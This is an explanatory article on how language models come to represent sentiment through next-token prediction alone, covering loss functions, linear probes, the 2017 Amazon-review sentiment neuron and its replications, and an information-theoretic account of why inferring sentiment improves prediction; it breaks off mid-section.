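# How language models learn concepts such as sentiment from predicting text, without labels

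## Training a network to predict text or to match labels

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next. Today's language models are neural networks, which turn input into output through long chains of multiplication, addition and simple nonlinear functions. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the adjustable numbers in those chains, called weights. The first and largest stage of training uses plain text.

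Sentiment is whether a passage is favourable or unfavourable to its subject. The obvious way to make a network recognise it is to have people label passages as positive or negative, then train the network to reproduce the labels. But a network trained only to predict text can also learn this distinction. The two kinds of training use nearly the same arithmetic.

*Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) uses a sentence from a film review as its opening example: "This film doesn't care about cleverness, wit or any other kind of intelligent humor." The sentence is negative, although nearly all its vivid words are pleasant.

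### Predicting the next token

Software first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, word fragments, characters or bytes (the units in which computers store text; a plain English letter takes one). Suppose the tokens are words and the network receives the prefix "This film doesn't care about cleverness, wit or any other". It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the probabilities are all positive and sum to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and only four candidate tokens. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

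The training program then looks up the token that came next, which in the film review is "kind". The loss at this position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to "kind", measured in bits if the logarithm is to base 2. If the network gave it a probability of 0.25, the loss is −log₂(0.25) = 2 bits. The loss would be 1 bit for a probability of 0.5, zero for a probability of 1, and about 10 bits for a probability of 0.001. The cross-entropy loss is the average of the losses at many positions.

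The program then uses a procedure called backpropagation to work backwards from the loss through every step of the calculation and find, for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to each token's score is the predicted probability minus the target, where the target is 1 for the token that occurred and 0 for all the others (if the loss is in bits, this is multiplied by a constant). For "kind" the slope is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, and for another token with a predicted probability of 0.10 it is +0.10. Descent goes against the slope, so the score of "kind" rises and the other tokens' scores fall, most of all for those the network had given the most probability. The formula for the loss contains no separate penalty for wrong tokens.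 As *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) points out, their probabilities are pushed down only because all the probabilities have to sum to one.

Then the prefix grows by one word and the process repeats. The added word is always the true one, "kind", even if the network favoured another. Jurafsky and Martin give the standard name for this, teacher forcing. In practice, the program computes the losses for a whole batch of text, averages them, and changes the weights once per batch. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) reprints the relevant lines from nanoGPT, a small public training program, in which the targets are only the input tokens shifted by one place.

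In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict Amazon product reviews one byte at a time and reached a loss of 1.12 bits per byte. A network that gave the correct next byte a probability of about 0.46 every time would have the same loss.

Even a perfect predictor has a loss above zero, because text is not fully predictable. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) gives the example "The food was", which "delicious", "expensive" and "bland" could all reasonably follow. Suppose that writers continue with "delicious" half the time and with each of the other two a quarter of the time. A network that gives exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 1.5 bits (1 bit half the time, 2 bits the other half), while one that gives each word a probability of a third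 has an average loss of 1.58 bits. In general, cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true frequencies in each context, so no other probabilities would give a loss below 1.5 bits here. Next-token training therefore pushes the network to learn all the continuations that people write after a given prefix and how often they write each one, rather than only the most likely continuation.

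### Matching a label

An explicit label is an answer that somebody attaches to an example text and that the model learns to reproduce. To make their labels, Socher and colleagues used a program to split 11,855 sentences from film reviews into 215,154 phrases, then paid people on Amazon's crowd-work site to rate them, with three judges per phrase. The judges used a slider with 25 positions, which started at neutral and ran from very negative to very positive. Most judges left it at one of five positions, so the team kept five classes. Researchers often simplify these further to just "positive" and "negative".

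The labels depend on who assigns them and what that person reads. Earlier work had already labeled the same sentences, half positive and half negative, according to the writer's overall verdict in the full review each sentence came from. When the new judges read the sentences on their own, many turned out to be arguably neutral. Neither set of labels is wrong, because the earlier labels record what the reviewer thought of the film and the new ones record how a stranger interprets a single sentence.

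In label training the network receives the whole sentence about cleverness and wit and gives a probability to each possible label. The label is "negative". If the network gave "negative" a probability of 0.25, the loss is again 2 bits, and backpropagation and gradient descent follow exactly as before. Written one under the other, the two losses are:

Next-token prediction: E[−log₂ q(next token | text so far)]

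Training on labels: E[−log₂ q(label | text)]

Here *q* is the probability that the network assigns, the bar means "given", and E is the average over the training examples. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that the next-token loss is very similar to the loss for sorting images into classes. A next-token predictor is formally a classifier with one class for every token in the vocabulary.

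A loss of 2 bits is poor when there are two labels but good when there are 50,000 tokens to choose from. With two labels, assigning equal probabilities gives a loss of 1 bit, and a loss of 2 bits means the network put three quarters of its probability on the wrong label. With 50,000 tokens, equal probabilities would give a loss of 15.6 bits. The film sentence supplies one label but fourteen next-word targets, one for each word, if a start marker is added so that the network can predict "This" too.

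### Supervised, unsupervised or self-supervised

Supervised learning uses examples that come with the right answers, and unsupervised learning uses examples that come without them. Next-token prediction fits neither description well, because every token serves as the right answer for the tokens before it, but nobody had to provide those answers.

Researchers disagree about what to call training a network to predict text. Radford and colleagues called it unsupervised in 2017, and *Entropy2Vec* (2025) still uses the term "unsupervised language modeling". *Diversity or Precision?*, also from 2025, treats the same objective as supervised learning. Jurafsky and Martin prefer self-supervised, because the natural order of the words provides the supervision and nobody needs to add labels. Self-supervised is probably the most exact of the three terms. All these writers describe the same procedure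 and disagree only about what counts as supervision.

For sentiment, the important difference between the two methods is where the correct answers come from. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, attributes the practical advantage of predicting text to the fact that its targets are built automatically from raw text, without human annotation, so the method scales to enormous collections. *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the Amazon experiment, likewise notes that data are easy to collect but labels are hard to produce in quantity.

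A chat assistant may well have been trained on explicit sentiment labels. After pretraining, the stage of pure text prediction, developers put such models through post-training, which includes further next-token training on instructions paired with good responses. One sample instruction in Jurafsky and Martin is to label the sentiment of "The movie wasn't that great". An assistant's skill at naming sentiment is therefore poor evidence of what a model can learn from prediction alone. Better evidence comes from networks that have only been pretrained, on text to which nobody added sentiment labels.

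### Looking for sentiment inside a network

The reviewer had an opinion of the film before writing the review, and that opinion influenced the choice of words. A property like this, which shapes the data without being part of it, is called a latent variable. The topic a writer has in mind and the age of the intended reader are also latent variables. A label is somebody's later judgement about the latent variable, not the variable itself, and judgements can differ, as the two sets of film labels show.

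In a simulation, the experimenter sets the latent variable and can therefore check it directly, which nobody can do with human writing. Wang generated artificial sequences whose tokens belonged to 16 "semantic groups" and trained a small network to predict the next token without giving it the groups. After training, the more two groups' typical contexts differed, the farther apart the groups tended to be in the numbers the network had learned for its tokens (a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched perfectly). These sequences are much tidier than film reviews, but the result shows that prediction alone can make a network's learned numbers reflect a hidden grouping.

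As a network processes text, it computes long lists of numbers. In Radford and colleagues' network, the list had 4,096 entries, and the network updated it after each byte. They describe the list as an "online summary" of the text so far, which holds whatever the network has learned to keep for predicting later bytes. A representation is a pattern in these numbers that carries information about the input. Each number in the list is a unit, or neuron. A unit that was high after favourable reviews and low after unfavourable ones would represent sentiment by itself.

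Sentiment may instead be represented by a direction, a fixed weighted combination of many units. For example, if the three units of a toy network have values 0.5, −0.5 and 0.9 after a review, and the direction has weights 0.6, −0.8 and 0, then the value along the direction is 0.6 × 0.5 + (−0.8) × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.9 = 0.7. The unit values change from review to review, and so does this total. If the total is reliably higher for favourable reviews, it tracks sentiment even if no single unit does. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0.

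In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) find such a direction with a common method. They used pairs of texts about the same event, one with a good outcome and one with a bad outcome. In one pair, a restaurant changes a reservation time and either tells its guests clearly or leaves them confused and waiting. They ran both texts through a language model, subtracted the internal numbers for the bad version from those for the good one, and averaged the differences over many events. Averaging tends to cancel out details specific to one event, such as the restaurant, and keep what the pairs have in common. In the three models they examined, the direction also worked well on events not used to compute it, but it typically accounted for only 17 to 30 percent of the difference within a single pair (by squared length).

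The other common tool is the linear probe, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced for image networks. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a trained network's internal numbers, computes a weighted sum of them for each class, and applies softmax. To probe for sentiment, researchers run labelled reviews through the text predictor, record its internal numbers, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. This training changes only the probe's few weights, so the text predictor learns nothing from the labels.

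A linear probe measures how easily information can be read out of a network. Processing a review can make its information about sentiment easier to read out, but can't add to it. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion, shown as a picture and as the raw code of the image file. The code holds at least as much information, but a person could recognise the lion only from the picture. Probe results need a baseline, because even random layers can make information easier to read out. When Alain and Bengio probed a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it, its random layers reduced the probe's error from 8 percent to 2 percent. A probe that succeeds on a trained language model therefore shows something about training only if it does clearly better than on an untrained one. Its success also doesn't show that the model uses the information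 the probe reads, a limit that *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) states for its own sentiment probes.

### The puzzle

The loss formula, E[−log₂ q(next token | text so far)], has no term for sentiment, and it would be the same if the training text were tax law or computer code. The loss depends only on the network's output probabilities, so two networks with the same outputs get the same loss even if they compute them differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, makes the general point that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

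Yet the Amazon network, which was trained only to predict the next byte, had a single unit that carried almost all of its sentiment signal. OpenAI said it was very surprised. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) briefly reviews later work that found sentiment along a direction in other language models and suggested that emotional content is spread over many neurons, so the single unit may have been peculiar to that network. It is more surprising that training produced a representation of sentiment at all, since nobody put sentiment into the loss, the targets or the design of the network.

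## The 2017 experiment that found a sentiment neuron

By 2017, researchers had spent almost three decades looking inside networks that predict sequences. They had found internal numbers that varied with properties nobody had labelled, though these properties were simpler than sentiment.

### Earlier networks that predicted text

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, used a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of internal numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. He used a program to generate 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a 29-word vocabulary, and trained the network to predict each next word. He encoded each word as 31 bits with only one bit switched on, a different one for each word, so the encoding made "cat" no more similar to "dog" than to "smash".

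After the network had gone through the text six times, Elman froze its weights, averaged the hidden state for each word over all its occurrences, and grouped the averages by similarity. Nouns separated from verbs. Within the nouns, living things separated from objects, and people from animals. Food and breakable objects also formed their own groups. He then replaced every "man" with a new word, "zog", and ran the new sentences through the frozen network. The average state for "zog" was related to the averages for other words in the same way as the average for "man" had been.

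Some of this grouping may come from the method. In a footnote, Elman passed on Tony Plate's warning that averaging could produce such groups even without learning. The hidden state depends on the preceding words, and words of the same class tend to follow similar words, so their averages will be close anyway. The "zog" test seems open to the same objection. The network's predictions are stronger evidence that it had learned something, because they came close to the true frequencies of the possible next words (an average cosine of 0.92, where 1 would mean identical proportions).

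Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, looked at single units instead of averages. They trained networks to predict the next character in Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux operating system. One unit's activation started high on each line and fell with every character until the line ended. Other units switched on inside quotation marks or code comments. Backpropagation reached back only 100 characters, yet the quotation unit stayed on through a passage of about 230. Karpathy and colleagues suggested that such units first develop on short passages and then also work on longer ones.

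Quotation marks and line breaks are characters in the text, so a unit can track them by switching on at one character and off at another. A unit can't track a reviewer's disappointment this way, because no particular character marks it.

### The network and its training

Radford and colleagues were looking for sentiment from the start. Earlier methods of representing sentences without labels had done worse on sentiment than supervised models, and the team suspected that the networks were too small and the training text unsuitable. One such method, skip-thought vectors, had learned from novels, which have little in common with reviews of consumer goods. The team therefore chose Amazon product reviews, which made sentiment more likely to matter. Without duplicates, the collection had 82 million reviews written between May 1996 and July 2014, totaling 38 billion bytes. The team trained its model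 to predict bytes partly because it was unclear whether such a low-level task could produce a high-level representation.

For the network they chose a design from Krause, Murray and colleagues (2016), in *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling*. LSTM stands for "long short-term memory", a kind of recurrent network in which each unit has a memory cell and three gates. The gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every byte. Two of them control what happens to the cell:

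new cell value = forget gate × old cell value + input gate × candidate value

The network computes the candidate, a number between −1 and 1, from the latest byte and the previous state. Suppose a cell holds 0.80, the forget gate is 0.95, the input gate is 0.10 and the candidate is −0.90. The new value is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.10 × (−0.90) = 0.67. If the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, a cell can keep almost the same value for hundreds of bytes, which is useful for tracking a lasting property such as a reviewer's opinion. The third gate, the output gate, sets how much of the cell's value passes to the prediction and the next step.

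An ordinary LSTM adds the contribution of the new byte to that of the previous state when it computes the gates and the candidate. The multiplicative version first computes an intermediate list of numbers:

*m* = (*W*₁*x*) ⊙ (*W*₂*h*)

Here *x* is the new byte, *h* is the previous state, *W*₁ and *W*₂ are tables of learned weights, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The list *m* then replaces *h* in the formulas for the gates and the candidate. In effect, each possible byte has its own rule for changing the state. Krause and colleagues argued that this helps a network make better predictions after an unexpected character. On a benchmark of mostly English text, their network had an average loss of 2.26 bits on the character after a surprising one, compared with 2.48 for a comparable stack of ordinary LSTM layers.

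Radford and colleagues found in preliminary trials that the multiplicative version also learned faster. Their network had a single layer of 4,096 units. Wolfram's *Sentiment Language Model Trained on Amazon Product Review Data*, a catalogue entry for the released network, lists 86,245,112 parameters, or about one for every review. The team trained the network for one pass through the corpus, in about a million updates, each on 128 stretches of 256 bytes. Backpropagation stopped at the edges of these stretches, but the training program carried the state over from one stretch to the next, so the network could still use information from earlier stretches. The pass took about a month on four graphics processors (GPUs), at the 12,500 characters per second that OpenAI reported, and reduced the loss to 1.12 bits per byte.

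### How a classifier exposed the unit

To test the representation, Radford and colleagues ran labelled reviews through the trained network and recorded its 4,096 cell values after the last byte of each review. They then trained a linear probe, a two-class logistic regression, on these values.

They added an L1 penalty to the probe's loss, which is a constant, λ, times the sum of the absolute values of the probe's weights:

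E[−log₂ q(label | cell values)] + λ(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*₄₀₉₆|)

The penalty pushes a small weight towards zero as hard as it pushes a large one. A weight stays nonzero only if it lowers the cross-entropy by more than it adds to the penalty, so many weights end up at exactly zero. The more common L2 penalty uses squared weights, so its push weakens as a weight shrinks, and it usually leaves many small weights in place.

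The team preferred an L1 penalty because it worked better with very few labels. This penalty generally helps when most of a classifier's inputs are irrelevant, and most of the information a network keeps to predict bytes probably has little to do with sentiment. According to OpenAI, the team then noticed that the trained probe used surprisingly few of the units, and found one that was highly predictive of sentiment by itself.

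Radford and colleagues examined this unit on reviews from the film site IMDB. Its final values formed two clearly separate humps, one for positive and one for negative reviews. A cut-off on this one number classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, while a probe on all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. A strong supervised classifier based on short word sequences had scored 91.87%, and the best published system, which learned from unlabelled reviews as well as labels, had scored 94.09%. They concluded from the small gap between 92.30% and 92.88% that a single number represented almost all the sentiment information the network kept.

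The unit's value also changed sensibly over the course of a review. Words like "best" and "horrendous" moved it sharply. In the sentence "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", it fell after "lost" and fell further at the end, although OpenAI pointed out that "in the film" has no sentiment of its own. A unit that only reacted to emotional words probably wouldn't do this.

The best-known result is from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of labelled film-review sentences that Socher and colleagues had built. With the labels reduced to positive and negative, a probe on all the units reached 91.8% accuracy, compared with the previous best of 90.2% from an ensemble of 30 models. The probe used only the 6,920 labels on whole training sentences, without the phrase labels that bring the total to 76,961. Radford and colleagues found it confusing that the probe scored 52.9% on the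 harder five-class version, slightly below the previous best of 53.6%.

The probe also needed very few labels. OpenAI reported that it matched one supervised neural network with 11 labelled sentences and the 30-model system with 232, while both of those had trained on all 6,920. These counts exclude the 82 million unlabelled reviews that the language model had learned from.

### Generating reviews with the unit fixed

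A network that predicts text can also write it. Software draws a byte at random according to the predicted probabilities, gives it to the network as the next input, and repeats. Radford and colleagues did this while holding the sentiment unit at 1 or −1 for every byte.

With the unit set to 1, the network produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!" and "Highly recommended and also very happy!" With the unit set to −1, one review ended "A waste of time and money" and another "Very disappointed." The negative reviews were less consistent. One opened with "Great little item", followed by a complaint that it was hard to attach to a crib. The team thought this might be because the corpus has more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews.

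When the experimenters changed the unit inside the running network, the text changed with it. This is evidence that the network uses the unit, which a probe's accuracy can't show. But they printed only five samples for each setting and didn't report how often the tone came out as intended, so we don't know how reliable the effect was. We also can't tell from this experiment how much the network depends on the unit when it is left alone.

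### Yelp and other weak results

Radford and colleagues also tried the network on a set of 598,000 labelled customer reviews of restaurants and other businesses from Yelp, far larger than their other datasets. Accuracy levelled off after about ten labels, and ten thousand times as many labels raised it by little more than one percentage point. They called this a "capacity ceiling". With all the labels, the probe reached 95.22%, slightly less than the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used the 500,000 most frequent sequences of up to five words.

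An accuracy of 95% is good, and it is higher than the network's score on film reviews. But when labels were plentiful, a month of training on 38 billion bytes gave no advantage over a much simpler method.

The team had several possible explanations. Hospitality, location and atmosphere matter in reviews of businesses but are absent from product reviews, so the network may not have learned to represent them. Yelp reviews are also longer than Treebank sentences, and the team thought that a network working byte by byte mainly represents the last few sentences of a document. A linear probe on fixed numbers also benefits only to a limited extent from additional labels, while a complex model trained for the task can keep improving. The team did not run an experiment to distinguish between these explanations, which could all be true.

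The network did worse outside reviews. In SICK, a test of semantic relatedness, a system judges how close two sentences are in meaning. The sentences come from descriptions of pictures and videos, such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish". The network's scores correlated with human judgements at 0.79, compared with 0.86 for skip-thought vectors, which were trained on novels. Radford and colleagues attributed this to the training text, and argued that it would be unrealistic to expect a network trained on novels to preserve the exact sentiment of a review, either. The network's advantage was uneven even in tasks close to sentiment. It scored 94.6% at telling subjective from objective sentences, against 95.5% for the best supervised model.

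### Repeating the experiment

The sentiment unit in the first network could have been an accident. In a later version of their paper, Radford and colleagues described a second network with the same settings except for the mathematical form of its weights. Its best single unit scored 92.42% on IMDB, almost the same as the first network's 92.30%. The researchers took this as a sign that different training runs converge on the same representation, but two networks trained by one team on one corpus are a small sample.

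The chip maker NVIDIA started a software project, *sentiment discovery*, to reproduce the result. In *Large Scale Language Modeling*, Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018) reported training the same design on Amazon reviews in about 18 hours on eight newer GPUs. That network had a loss of 1.117 bits per character, and a probe on it scored 90.2% on the Treebank and 91.9% on IMDB. With 128 GPUs, they made three passes through the data in about four hours, with only slightly worse results. A network with 8,192 units reached a loss of 1.038 bits and 93.8% on the Treebank. These accuracies come from probes on all the units, so they confirm that the network as a whole represents sentiment but don't show whether any single unit does.

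Puri and colleagues also published the runs that went badly, which may be the most useful for understanding how prediction relates to sentiment. In many of them, the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps in gradient descent, was too high or too low for the amount of text in each update, so the network predicted poorly. The runs below all used networks with 4,096 units, trained for one pass through the reviews.

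| Loss on Amazon reviews (bits per character) | Treebank accuracy | IMDB accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.476 | 65.4% | 67.3% |
| 1.380 | 75.2% | 74.8% |
| 1.280 | 79.4% | 77.6% |
| 1.218 | 87.1% | 87.9% |
| 1.162 | 89.0% | 90.1% |
| 1.110 | 89.0% | 92.1% |

The probe scored higher on the Treebank when the network predicted reviews better, at least until the loss fell to about 1.16 bits, after which scores stayed around 89% or 90%. The runs differed in learning rate and in the amount of text per update, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But it partly fills a gap in the 2017 paper, which didn't probe an untrained or poorly trained network. A linear probe on a large recurrent network reaches 90% only if the network has learned to predict the reviews well.

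### How much of the sentiment is in one unit?

In 2019, Donnelly and Roegiest challenged the claim that one unit held almost all the information about sentiment in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*. They first trained their own copy of the network and again found a unit that stood out in the probe. As in NVIDIA's copy, its sign was reversed, so its value was high for negative reviews. This reversal doesn't affect how well the network predicts text. If the signs of a unit's candidate and of all the weights leading out of the unit change together, the network makes exactly the same predictions, so the loss is the same for both versions.

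They then went back to the released network and trained three kinds of probe on it. One took all 4,096 units as input, one only the sentiment unit, and one all the units except that one.

| Units given to the probe | Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes sentences | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |
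| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |

IMDB was a favourable choice for the original claim. A probe that uses the single unit is just 0.8 percentage points less accurate there than one that uses all the units, but the gap is at least 3 points on the other three datasets. On the Treebank, the single-unit probe makes 39 percent more errors than the full probe.

The probe clearly didn't need the sentiment unit, since deleting it made little difference to accuracy. On the Treebank, accuracy rose by 0.11 points, which Donnelly and Roegiest took as a sign that the unit can do harm. That conclusion seems too strong, because 0.11 points is about one sentence in 900, and deleting the unit lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 points on the other collections.

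They also trained probes on 1,000 random sets of 100 units each, using the Treebank. Most of these probes did better than the sentiment unit alone. Each set had only about a 2.4 percent chance of including the sentiment unit, so nearly all of them lacked it. When the researchers instead removed units one at a time, starting with those that had the largest weights in the probe, accuracy stayed above that of the sentiment unit alone until about 100 units were left.

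This refutes the claim that nearly all the sentiment information sits in one unit. Many of the other 4,095 units could contain the same information and still add little to the score on IMDB. If a phone number is written down in two places, the second copy adds nothing to the first, and losing either copy does no harm. So the gain of only 0.58 points doesn't show that the other units contain little relevant information, as Radford and colleagues had argued.

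The result for the single unit holds despite this criticism. One number out of 4,096, in a network that never received a sentiment label, correctly classifies 88.5% of Treebank sentences and 91.5% of IMDB reviews. Random sets needed about a hundred numbers to do better, and a probe with a hundred weights has much more freedom to fit the labels than a probe with one. But Donnelly and Roegiest found other single units that came close, so the sentiment unit may be less exceptional than its name suggests. Why training concentrated so much information about sentiment in one unit is a separate question about how networks represent concepts.

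The deletions also don't show whether the language model uses the unit. Donnelly and Roegiest removed it only from the probe's inputs and left the language model unchanged. To find out whether the model depends on the unit, an experimenter would have to disable it inside the network and measure how much worse the predictions become. The 2017 samples, generated with the unit held at a fixed value, are closer to such a test, though there were few of them.

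In another experiment, they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence in the Treebank and kept the original labels. The accuracy of the probe on all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, hardly better than guessing. Adding "Terrible" instead lowered it to 72.16%. One extra word had little effect on IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long, but ten extra positive words cut the accuracy there to 50.30%.

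The probe in these tests received only the state after the last byte. When Donnelly and Roegiest gave it the average of each unit over the whole text, accuracy was 89.13% on the Treebank with "Wonderful" added and 89.73% on IMDB with ten positive words added. So the network's earlier states had carried the earlier opinion, but the final state mostly reflected the last words. On unaltered Treebank sentences, averaging was less accurate than using the final state, at 88.03% against 91.76%. Radford and colleagues had suspected that their network gave more weight to the end of long reviews, and these results fit that suspicion. Favoring recent text is a weakness in a sentiment classifier, but the network's task was to predict the next byte, and for that the most recent turn in a review may matter more than the overall verdict.

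## Why inferring sentiment improves the prediction of text

Radford and colleagues suggested that their network came to represent sentiment because opinion is such an important part of a review that estimating it probably helps a good deal in predicting the text. They didn't work out how much it helps, but this can be calculated because the loss is measured in bits.

Suppose a review has reached the words "so overall I'm very", and the next word can only be "happy" or "disappointed". Favourable and unfavourable reviews are equally common, and the next word is "happy" with probability 0.9 in favourable reviews and 0.1 in unfavourable ones. These numbers are invented, but Andreas (2022) points out in *Language Models as Agent Models* that real reviewers disagree about whether a product is good, while each review usually keeps to one attitude. The early words of a review are therefore evidence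 about its later ones.

### The cost of a wrong prediction

Let *X* be the next token and *C* all the text so far. Let *p* be the true probability that writers continue *C* with a given token, and *q* the probability that the network gives it. For any token,

−log₂ *q* = −log₂ *p* + log₂(*p*/*q*)

Averaging both sides over real text splits the expected loss into two parts:

expected loss = H(*X* | *C*) + E[D(*p* ‖ *q*)]

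H(*X* | *C*) is the entropy of the next token given the text so far, which is the loss of a predictor whose probabilities are exactly right. D(*p* ‖ *q*) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log₂(*p*/*q*) over the tokens that writers use. It is the number of bits that the network's wrong probabilities add to the loss. The divergence is zero if *p* and *q* match and positive if they don't. Training can lower only the divergence, so the lowest possible loss is the entropy, which is 1.5 bits for "The food was".

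If the review is certainly favourable, the entropy of the next word is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits. A network that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit, so its divergence is 0.531 bits.

*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) uses these same probabilities to separate two causes of excess loss. If the network's internal numbers are identical after a favourable and an unfavourable review, the output layer, which turns those numbers into probabilities, has to give the same prediction for both. Its best prediction is 0.5 for each word, which gives a loss 0.531 bits above the entropy. Predicting 0.6 and 0.4 instead adds another 0.029 bits. A better output layer would remove only those 0.029 bits, because removing the other 0.531 requires internal numbers that differ between favourable and unfavourable reviews.

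Predictions can also be poor when a representation has lost no information. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) describes a representation that holds two random bits in swapped order. An output layer that expects the original order will predict badly from it.

### What the earlier text can add

Let *L* be the last few words of the context, here "so overall I'm very". The best predictor that sees only *L* has a loss of H(*X* | *L*), which is 1 bit in the example. The best predictor that sees the whole context has a loss of H(*X* | *C*). The difference is

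I(*X*; *C* | *L*) = H(*X* | *L*) − H(*X* | *C*)

This quantity, called conditional mutual information, is the number of bits by which the whole context reduces uncertainty about the next token for a predictor that already has the last few words. It can't be negative, because a predictor can always ignore the extra text.

Now let *Z* be the sentiment of the review, and assume that the earlier text helps only through *Z*. For a predictor that has *Z* and *L*, the rest of the context then adds nothing. *I Predict Therefore I Am* makes a similar assumption about hidden concepts in general, and *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) derives from it that the right prediction is a weighted average:

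P("happy" | *C*) = P(favourable | *C*) × 0.9 + P(unfavourable | *C*) × 0.1

The weights are the posterior, meaning the probability of each sentiment given the text so far. Under this assumption there is a ceiling on what the earlier text can contribute:

I(*X*; *C* | *L*) ≤ I(*X*; *Z* | *L*)

The right-hand side is what a predictor would gain from receiving the sentiment itself, which is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. This is a ceiling because a predictor with *C* alone can't do better than one with both *Z* and *C*, which by assumption does no better than one with *Z* and *L*. The two sides are equal if the text leaves no doubt about the sentiment. Otherwise the gap is the amount by which the remaining doubt reduces the gain.

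Suppose the review described the product earlier as "sturdy", a word four times as common in favourable reviews as in unfavourable ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the review is favourable rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 0.8. The probability of "happy" becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the expected loss falls to 0.827 bits. A second cue of the same strength would multiply the odds by four again if it were independent of the first given the sentiment.

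| Evidence in the earlier text | Posterior for "favourable" | Probability of "happy" | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| One favourable cue (4:1) | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.827 bits |
| Two favourable cues (16:1) | 0.941 | 0.853 | 0.602 bits |
| Certainty | 1 | 0.9 | 0.469 bits |

Two cues can also disagree. If every review contains two cues and each indicates the correct sentiment 80% of the time, they agree in 68% of reviews. In the other 32% they cancel, so the odds return to 1:1 and the loss is 1 bit. The average loss is 0.68 × 0.602 + 0.32 × 1 = 0.730 bits, which is still lower than with one cue. Extra evidence can make the prediction in a particular review less certain, but it can't make predictions worse on average if the predictor uses it correctly.

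The limit of 0.531 bits applies to each word of this kind, so the savings from inferring sentiment can add up over a long review. A predictor that already infers sentiment as well as possible would gain much less from being given it at the start, because the text gradually reveals the same information. Its total saving over the whole review could not exceed the entropy of *Z*, which is 1 bit for two equally common sentiments.

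### One running number

Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. In log-odds to base 2, a 4:1 cue for a favourable review counts +2, two such cues count +4, and a 4:1 cue for an unfavourable review counts −2. If *s* is the total, starting from zero because the two kinds of review are equally common, then

P(favourable | *C*) = 2ˢ / (1 + 2ˢ)

With *s* = 4 this gives 16/17, or 0.941, as in the table. A review with three favourable cues and one unfavourable cue also has *s* = 4, so it gives the same prediction, whatever the order of the cues. Chedid makes the same point with two biased coins. Someone who repeatedly tosses one of them without knowing which needs only the number of heads minus the number of tails to predict the next toss.

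If a latent variable has two values, one running total can hold all the evidence about it from the text so far. A variable with five values, such as a star rating, may need four numbers. The memory cells in Radford and colleagues' recurrent network could keep such a total by adding to their old values. That makes a single sentiment unit possible, though it doesn't explain why training produced one. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) found that small transformers, a newer design, can also learn to carry posteriors over hidden states when trained on artificial sequences.

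A predictor has to keep track of the total even through stretches of text where it makes no difference. Halfway through the word "hammock", the reviewer's opinion has almost no effect on the next letter, but it will matter again a few words later. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) show in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that a predictor can safely treat two histories as the same if they lead to the same probabilities for the entire future. If the histories agree only on the next token, treating them as the same will make some later prediction worse. A recurrent network can't reread the earlier text, so it has to keep the sentiment in its state until it matters again.

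A plain sum is right only if the sentiment stays fixed. Suppose the reviewer's attitude has a 10% chance of switching between one sentence and the next. A posterior of 0.941 then falls to 0.941 × 0.9 + 0.059 × 0.1 = 0.853 before the next sentence begins, and *s* falls from 4 to about 2.5. One number is still enough, but older cues count for less. This may partly explain why the network that Donnelly and Roegiest tested gave so much weight to the last words of a review.

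### Negation and other cues made of several words

Real cues aren't independent. A reviewer who has written "great" once is likely to write it again, so counting the second "great" at full strength would overstate the evidence. The exact rule is to compare how probable each new word is in favourable and unfavourable reviews that have begun in the same way:

*s* = sum over words of log₂ [P(word | favourable, earlier text) / P(word | unfavourable, earlier text)]

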